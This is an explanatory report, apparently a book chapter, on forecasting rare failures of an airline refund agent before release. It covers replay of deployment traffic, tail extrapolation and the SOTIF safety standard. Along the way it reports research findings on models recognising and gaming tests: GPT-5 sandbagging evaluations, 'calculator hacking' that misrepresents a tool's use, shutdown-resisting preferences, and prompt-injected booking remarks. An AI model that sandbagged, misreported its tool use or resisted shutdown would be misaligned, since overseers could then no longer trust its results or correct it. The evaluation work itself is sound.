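A company that already runs one model can use its traffic to test the next. OpenAI described an early version of this method in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They picked random user messages from past traffic, cut off each conversation after that message and had the new model write the next reply. A model judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the same judge checked replies from real traffic, so the researchers could compare the predicted and observed rates.

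The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures gives the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, in real use.

| Kind of reply | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
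| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents it as a search. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7.

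Among the categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half between releases, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right in 7 of 13. The hard prompts are even less useful for estimating rates. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of those about sexual content and 16.9% of those about violence, which are about 60 times and over 1,200 times the respective rates in real traffic. No single correction factor would convert the test rates into real ones, and OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 system card that these error rates do not represent average traffic.

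However, a simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as replay. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, it was closer in 8, but a developer cannot know which categories those are until after the release. Williams and colleagues also improved their method after GPT-5.4 launched, though before they looked at its results, so the figures in the table are not strictly pre-launch forecasts.

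Most of the largest errors came from the replay's set-up. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the refund agent because its environment is simpler than ChatGPT's. The airline can restore a copy of its booking database and give the agent the same four tools.

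Where a copy isn't possible, another model can simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and asked a judge to pick the real session from each pair. The judge initially mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the tool simulator received the original session, the code as it stood, past tool results and read-only access to services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart.

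Like staff transcripts, replay tests a single reply. In early trials, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were predicting misbehavior in general chat, where a wrong early answer may matter less than it does in a refund conversation. They also left out conversations with attached files, so an airline that copied the method exactly would never test the agent on an attached doctor's letter.

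The airline can replay its own traffic only from the second version onward. For a first launch, it might use public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access. Rates of misbehavior predicted from 100,000 of these chats were usually within a factor of three of the real rates. But for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the chats had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting, so they poorly represent conversations with customers arguing about a fare.

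### Evaluation awareness

Even a perfect sample of inputs gives misleading results if the model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions.

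A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning for mentions of being tested. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

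OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research, an independent organization that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. It concluded, as quoted in Transformer, that given the higher rates of awareness, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

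The effect on the zero-failure bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the model recognizes a share a of the tests, never fails on those, and recognizes tests regardless of whether they would otherwise make it fail. Then n clean tests are worth only n × (1 − a), and the limit is about

3 / (n × (1 − a))

If a model recognizes a random 5% of its tests, 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of one failure in 950 conversations. If it recognizes a random 99%, they support a limit of one in ten. If it recognizes exactly the tests that would have exposed a failure, the 3,000 tests support no limit. These are worst cases, because a model that recognizes a test may well behave as it would have anyway.

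Most of the refund agent's failures seem likely to show up in tests even if the agent notices it is being tested. Noticing a test might make the agent more careful, but it doesn't give an agent that misreads "outbound" any new skill. Tests for dangerous behavior differ because they measure what a model chooses to do when it could misbehave without being caught. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes GPT-5 deliberately underperforming in tests to keep its capabilities for a longer-term goal. It is hard to see what an airline's agent would gain by hiding its grasp of the refund policy. Williams and colleagues also found no explicit reasoning about alignment tests when GPT-5.2 took ordinary tests of ability.

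The exceptions are probably the tests that look staged. The agent may recognize a test when a booking remark orders it to empty an account, or when a customer asks outright for a stranger's itinerary. The airline can easily check for this by presenting the same requests twice, once with test data such as round prices and a passenger called Test User, and once inside a real transcript with a restored booking. If the agent follows the rules more often in the first set, its clean results there are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

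### How use changes after launch

The operational profile keeps changing, partly because of the agent. Customers who learn that a refund takes two minutes will ask for refunds they would previously have given up on, and they will repeat whatever wording seemed to work last time. Transcripts from before the launch don't contain those requests.

Events can change the mix much faster. Suppose the agent fails in 2% of conversations about flights cancelled by a strike. If these conversations make up 1% of traffic, they cause 200 failures a month. If their share rises to 30%, they cause 6,000, even though the agent has not changed.

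Williams and colleagues found that, in ChatGPT, the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from that model to its successor. OpenAI also adjusted system prompts during those weeks, so users did not cause all of the variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to smooth out seasonal effects, but they now suspect that the most recent traffic would have predicted better. An airline might want both recent and older conversations, since last week's show the current mix and last August's show a summer peak.

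A rewritten policy changes the right answers as well as the inputs. If the airline extends its cancellation window from 24 hours to 48, an old transcript about a booking made 30 hours earlier now records the wrong decision. Testers can correct that decision by hand, but they have no transcripts from customers who didn't write in because they knew the old rule excluded them.

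## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

After 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the zero-failure bound for the refund agent is still 1,000 failures a month. Lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many failure-free tests.

| Limit on average failures a month | Failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
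| 1 | 1 in a million | 3 million |

The airline might accept the second row for wrongful refunds. For disclosures of other customers' data, it would want the last row, which requires three million conversations, or three months of traffic. Even then, the limit is on the average failure rate, so a single month can be worse. An agent that fails on average once in a million conversations has a 26% chance of failing at least twice in any given month. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a target of one failure in a billion and gets three billion tests.

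Replaying real traffic has the same limit. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations through new models and estimated that the lowest rate at which they could detect a new kind of misbehavior was about 0.003%. At that rate, the refund agent would fail 30 times a month.

### Elicitation probability

A passed test doesn't show how likely the agent was to fail. An agent might pass two test conversations, yet fail the first in one run out of 50 and the second in one run out of ten billion. The elicitation probability of an input is the probability that a single sampled response to it shows a given behavior. This is p(x) in the earlier formula for the failure rate.

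Many inputs that look safe have a small but nonzero probability of eliciting a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. With random sampling turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

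A model judged the answers, and its mistakes accumulate over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one harmless answer for 63% of the requests. The higher figures may therefore be inflated, although the large gap between models suggests that much of the effect is real.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed using elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that the tests never produced. They observed that the highest elicitation probability in a sample grows predictably with sample size. A developer can measure that growth in a small test and extend it to the number of inputs expected after launch.

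### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The method, with natural logarithms throughout, has five steps:

1. Draw m test inputs (Jones and colleagues call them queries) and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of m scores counts as a one-in-(m + 1) score, the second highest as two in (m + 1), and so on.
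4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of its rarity on the other.
5. Extend the line to the rarity that matters after launch.

The score spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. Adding a constant c to the score raises p to the power e^(−c). For example, adding 0.3 turns p into p^0.74, so a probability of 3.6% becomes 8.5%.

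Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n queries. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and log(1/n) = −log n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula with log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a follow-up to Jones and colleagues' work, gives the version derived here.

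The formula implies that each tenfold increase in n raises the highest score by about 2.3/|a|. Suppose this increase is 0.3 and the riskiest of 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of 3.6%.

| Number of queries | Highest score expected | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.20 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | −0.90 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | −0.60 | 16% |
| 100,000 | −0.30 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 37% |

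The 37% risk applies to one conversation in a month of traffic, so it adds about 0.4 expected failures. Most of the failures come from the many conversations with a risk of 1% to 4%. If the line held for the riskiest 100,000 of a million conversations, they would produce about 2,200 failures a month. An agent this unreliable would fail about seven of 3,000 ordinary tests, so the airline could discover the problem without a forecast.

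The forecast is more useful when the risks are too small for ordinary tests to reveal. Suppose the riskiest of 3,000 test conversations has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, and the score again rises by 0.3 per tenfold increase. Running each conversation once would almost certainly produce no failures. The forecast for the riskiest conversation in a month is about 0.45%, 450 times the highest probability in the test set.

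The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws tends toward one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given value is almost a straight line for high values. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this family by analogy with how regularly a language model's errors shrink with longer training. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but the data can still contradict it.

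### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract the answer. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both. They mostly measured the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, calculating it directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text.

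They divided the queries into small test sets and large sets that stood in for deployment, then used the small sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the large ones. Their baseline, which they call log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

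| What they forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in all queries (from 1,000 tests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test and deployment sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Most of these errors are between two tiny probabilities, and the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below two percentage points.

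The average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Forecasts from the bell curve improved by only 0.08, presumably because ordinary queries provide little information about extreme ones.

Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer. The straight-line forecast underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

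Counting only one fixed sentence as a failure is narrow, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, about a factor of 1.5, but extended to at most 10,000 queries. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted that one would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

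In another experiment, closer to a scoped deployment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions under each one. Some answers showed a misaligned preference, such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the forecasting method and the baseline did about equally well. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what an agent with tools would do.

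### What the forecast assumes

The test queries must come from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing both sets from one pool. The airline's substitute for its operational profile can look accurate on common requests and still give a misleading forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough queries, the highest scores from two distributions can differ by any amount even when the distributions are almost identical by standard measures of distance.

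The test set must also contain the kinds of input that carry the most risk. If one conversation in 100,000 includes a booking remark with hidden instructions, a test set of 3,000 conversations will probably contain none. The line then describes only the other conversations, and the airline could not tell from the fit that anything was missing.

Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of this with real prompts, taken from WildChat and marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which were versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about an eightfold extrapolation, and the result was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

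In the misuse experiment, by contrast, the forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a line through ten scores is too high on average even when the true relationship is exactly straight, because of how the method estimates the rarity of each score. A rare and risky kind of input lowers the forecast. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about each substance from one set of instructions, so their queries were probably more uniform than real users' prompts. If so, the refund agent's traffic is more like the harder case, in which some inputs are both rare and risky and the forecast can be too low.

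The direction of the error also depends on what the tester measures. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast an automated toxicity rating from 5,000 WildChat prompts, their forecasts were too high on average, apparently because the rating has a maximum and the extrapolated line continues past it. Adding a safety margin would therefore correct some forecasts and worsen others.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its risk scores follow the line. They tried this in a password game, where a system prompt contains a secret and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong computer-generated attacks, so most test sets of 44 prompts had none. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters, and an airline that rents a model usually can't train it this way.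 Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts also assume that users do not adapt, so they do not cover a customer who revises each message after reading the agent's reply. The tester has to define the failure in advance as well, because otherwise there is no way to score it.

### Measuring very small probabilities

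Fitting the line requires ten inputs with a measured probability above zero, because an estimate of zero has no score (log 0 is undefined). If the airline ran each of its 3,000 test conversations 100 times, it would need 300,000 runs and would still see no failures in most conversations with an elicitation probability below about one in 100. Jones and colleagues had this problem when they sampled answers, so they raised the number of samples from 100 to 500 where too few queries showed any failure.

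Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by applying importance sampling to the model's answers. They adjust the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. Of 500 samples, about 50 are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers for a stable estimate that low. On their benchmarks, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

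The lower-compute estimates also showed how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 0.15% with the riskiest rewording. The elicitation probability of one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a request.

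The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the wordings at random, and each request had 25 wordings, so nearly every request appeared in both groups. The experiment therefore tested predictions for new wordings of requests already in the sample, while the airline's customers will also make requests that its tests never included.

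This method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested only single messages. An airline that rents its model might have a partial substitute. A forbidden refund is a tool call with a nearly fixed form, so if the supplier reveals the model's probabilities, the airline could stop a test conversation just before the decision and read the probability of the refund. This would be harder with a model that writes out its reasoning first, because the probability would depend on the reasoning it wrote.

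### Searching for rare inputs

Other researchers estimate how often a random input triggers a failure, without measuring each input's elicitation probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. They tested methods for estimating how often small models with one to four layers would choose a particular next word, or fragment of a word, given random text from a specified distribution. They first established the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 4.3 billion runs. Each method then had about 65,000 runs to estimate them.

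"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output. Activation extrapolation starts from the model's internal signals on ordinary inputs. The better version of this second approach splits each signal into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently, so it can combine any first part with any second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones.

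Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling can't work if its search never finds an input that triggers the failure, while the other approach doesn't need such an input. The tests of both were very different from the refund agent's deployment, since the texts were random sequences of words or characters and the "failure" was a single choice of word. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by breaking the rare event into a series of more likely steps, much as Norden and colleagues did for car crashes.

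*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the staged method to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies. It converts random points in a numerical space into prompts and concentrates on the prompts that produce the most extreme replies. The paper uses as few as 200 test prompts to estimate how often the two models would produce excessively long output.

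The probabilities apply only to prompts generated in this way. The conversion picks the nearest token at each position separately, so the resulting prompt may not read like anything a customer would type. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how common a behavior is in deployment.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a method closer to ordinary testing. It applies importance sampling to a benchmark, drawing more questions from the parts a model is likely to fail. The estimated failure rate can be corrected for this oversampling because the benchmark's creators define how often each kind of question appears.

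Adversarial search looks for failures without correcting for how likely each input is in use. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find inputs too rare to ever occur in use, and can also miss failures by searching in the wrong place. Wu and Hilton note that any search method could supply a probability estimate if the tester could calculate how likely each input was under the real distribution. The airline would need that probability for every message that caused a failure, and nobody knows the chance that a customer will type a given 40-word complaint. A language model trained on staff transcripts could provide a guess, but the guess would be least reliable for the strange messages the search finds.

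Forecasts can make the search for failures more efficient. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice, and 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes prompts that have shown no failure in a few runs and ranks them by how likely more runs are to expose one. The airline could use such a ranking to choose which conversations to rerun before launch.

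## Known and unknown unsafe scenarios

Testers have to define a rare failure before they can forecast it, but some failures that surprise a developer after launch were not defined beforehand. The car industry addresses such failures in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called SOTIF.

### Hazards without a broken part

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, while SOTIF covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The camera, computer and brakes all work as designed, but the software isn't accurate enough at telling signs from vehicles.

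The standard's term for such a weakness is a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as a following-distance rule that omits a case, or a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that sets off the hazardous behavior, in this case whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies both standards to a hands-off driving feature that should switch on only on suitable highways. The hazard was that perception software might wrongly classify a road as suitable. Both analyses put the possible harm at severe injury. ISO 26262 still gave the hazard its lowest rating, because the driver remains responsible for the car, while SOTIF required the developer to assess the remaining risk.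 The refund agent has the same weakness because the model itself determines whether a request belongs to its job, and it can misread "outbound" without any part breaking, just as the perception software can misclassify a road.

### The four classes of scenario

SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four resulting areas by number. The examples in the table are ours.

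| Area | Class | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A customer cancels an hour after booking, and testers have seen the agent handle this correctly |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Testers have found that the agent miscounts the 24-hour window for customers in some time zones |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | None can be given, because describing one would make it known |
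| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A customer asks for a refund in rhyme, which nobody has tried, and the agent would cope |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One scenario in area 3 that occurs daily can matter more than a thousand that each occur once a decade.

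Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, give a simplified version of the process:

1. The developer specifies what the system should do.
2. Engineers identify risks and record those whose consequences are acceptable.
3. For the others, they look for causes, meaning the triggering conditions.
4. If the system would respond unacceptably to one of these, they change the system and return to step 1.
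5. In verification, they test the system on the known hazardous scenarios.
6. In validation, they look for unknown hazardous scenarios. Any they find become known.
7. They estimate how likely the system is to meet a hazardous scenario that is still unknown, and accept the risk if that is small enough.

Finding a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a repair moves it from area 2 to area 1. A repair can make the system more capable, but the standard also lets developers restrict a function or hand control to the driver, much as an airline could pass requests in unsupported languages to its staff. Even a narrow system can require a lot of work. Borg and colleagues produced a large safety case when they applied a companion method for machine learning to a pedestrian-braking system that ran only in a simulator, in a deliberately minimal operational design domain (ODD).

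### Two tests and no fixed number

In verification, engineers know the scenario, so they can run it and, if they also know how often it occurs, assess its risk directly. In validation, they can't list the scenarios, so they sample driving and use the results to argue that any remaining unsafe scenarios are rare enough. ISO's example of a validation target is a run of Y hours without hazardous behavior, which is a form of the zero-failure bound.

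The standard gives no value for Y. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) report in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and correction, but none for finding out how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. They reviewed 159 articles on generating driving scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements.

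Developers therefore set their own limit. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for doing so, including that a system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, or that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under the first principle, the airline would compare the agent with its staff. If employees pay one wrongful refund per 2,000 chats, the agent would need about 6,000 conversations without a wrongful refund to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

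ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, does not fill the gap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes it for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, an assumption that does not hold for level 3 systems.

### Published work on language models

Few researchers have applied these standards to language models. The closest work is *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that control a car. The researchers used Talk2Drive, open-source software that transcribes a driver's spoken command, has a language model interpret it and turns the result into an instruction to the vehicle. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 30 commands for highways, intersections and parking.

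Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, while others took many seconds, too long for steering. The models also made consistent errors in the instructions they produced, and one refused a command to stop. The researchers tried to build a safety argument that the car would not steer too late. They used SOTIF to address delays and ISO/PAS 8800 to address a model that does not act as the driver intends, and found the available solutions incomplete for both problems.

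Feakins and colleagues present their tests as evidence that these failures exist, not as an estimate of how often they happen. In SOTIF terms, they moved some scenarios from unknown to known and did not attempt the statistical argument. They also point out that safety engineers usually follow a model from the choice of training data onward, which a company that buys a general-purpose model cannot do.

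*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to write layouts for a simulator that tests navigation software. If the software violates a safety limit at any moment of the run, the framework counts the layout as a triggering condition and flags it as an area 3 scenario. The simulator can check for violations automatically because distances are numbers. Code can check the refund agent's payments in the same way, but not its statements about the policy.

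No published study seems to have applied the whole process to a text-only deployment, so the following application to the refund agent is our own.

### Triggering conditions for the refund agent

Suppose a customer books a return trip at 7 a.m., flies out at 10 a.m. and asks to cancel that evening. The 24-hour rule covers her booking, so the agent refunds the whole fare, including the flight she has taken. The model followed the rule, so the fault is a gap in the specification. The triggering condition is a partly used ticket booked less than a day ago, and the airline can check for it in its database. Testers can try every combination of hours since booking and number of flights taken, then close the gap with a new clause and a check in the refund tool.

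Suppose a customer in Los Angeles booked at 8 p.m. on Monday and asks to cancel at 11 p.m. on Tuesday, 27 hours later. The booking record uses universal time, so it shows 3 a.m. on Tuesday. If the agent compares that with the customer's local time, it counts 20 hours and pays a refund that the policy forbids. The policy is clear, but the model gets the arithmetic wrong. Testers can again describe the scenario with numbers (the time difference and the hours since booking) and concentrate on cases near the 24-hour limit. The best fix is to have ordinary code count the hours.

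These two scenarios behave much like driving scenarios. Birkemeyer and colleagues describe a typical driving scenario as a set of ranges from which testers pick concrete values. For example, a car drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. ISO (2022) has a standard vocabulary for describing scenarios, and software can convert recorded drives into OpenSCENARIO, a format that simulators read. Reichenbächer and colleagues can describe how a car's speed or sideways position changes during one action, such as braking, with six coefficients.

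Physics also limits how a traffic scene can change. A pedestrian walking at 6 km/h moves at most 17 centimeters in a tenth of a second, so an engineer who knows the current scene can bound the next one. By contrast, an airline customer's next message can be about anything, in any language and of any length the chat window accepts.

Testers cannot state the full range of a triggering condition that consists of words. Suppose a customer writes "your colleague on the phone said I'd get my money back", and the agent gives weight to a promise it can't check. Testers can write this scenario, run it and repair the failure. But the promise might also come from a gate agent, an email or the customer's sister, it might be firm or vague, and the customer might mention it in the first message or the sixth. No agreed language exists for specifying "all conversations in which a customer reports a promise",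 so a pass covers only the conversations the testers wrote and those that closely resemble them.

The airline also needs to know how often the trigger occurs in the situations where it does harm. SOTIF requires engineers to account for the dependence between the trigger and those situations. Suppose 2% of all conversations mention a promise by an employee and 1% are about a flight cancelled by a strike. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 200 conversations a month. But many stranded travelers phone the airline before they open the chat. If 30% of the conversations about strike cancellations mention a promise, the number is 3,000.

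Whether SOTIF covers a scenario also depends on intent. Suppose a travel agent adds the remark "full refund approved by manager" to a booking, believing it to be true, and the refund agent pays. SOTIF would treat this as a triggering condition. If a fraudster writes the same remark, it falls outside the standard, which excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Carmakers can leave attacks to a separate standard because an attack on a car's software rarely looks like traffic. The airline's model receives identical text in both cases, so the airline has to fix them together, and it can use the statistical argument only for honest customers.

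Failures that come from knowledge outside the task mostly begin in area 3, because a tester who starts from the refund policy has no reason to think of them.

### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that finding and fixing scenarios may not be enough. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he assumes that an automated vehicle meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles and compares two possible explanations. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will show each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal only 1% of them, and after engineers fix those, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

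The same thing could happen to the refund agent. Suppose it fails in one of every 1,000 conversations and the airline tests it on 30,000.

| | Few common kinds of failure | Many rare kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Failures a month before repairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures found in the tests | About 30 | About 30 |
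| Kinds found exactly once | 1 or 2 | About 30 |
| Failures a month after repairing every kind found | About 50 | About 997 |

Engineers would do at least as much repair work in the right-hand case, with almost no benefit. Koopman calls the method that fails here "drive/fail/fix" in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*. Rerunning the failed tests after the repairs would hide the problem. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox", in which debugging a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs that those tests can find.

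The table also assumes that every repair works. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts this for systems that learn their behavior from data. He cites a news report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He adds that a rare case may consist of ordinary things in an unusual combination. For example, a person resting a hand on a stop sign's pole and a construction worker holding a stop sign involve the same objects but require a car to behave differently. Customers' messages also contain many such combinations.

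It is uncertain whether surprises on the road follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, since about half of the different words in a long text typically appear only once, but this doesn't show that an agent's failures do.

The total risk can also be low when the tail is heavy. The zero-failure bound limits the overall failure rate whether there are ten kinds of failure or 10,000, and Waymo's cars have a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers despite any rare situations that remain. But if the measured rate is too high and the tail is heavy, the airline cannot reach an acceptable rate by repairing failures one at a time. It would need changes that reduce many kinds of failure at once, such as a refund tool that enforces the rules.

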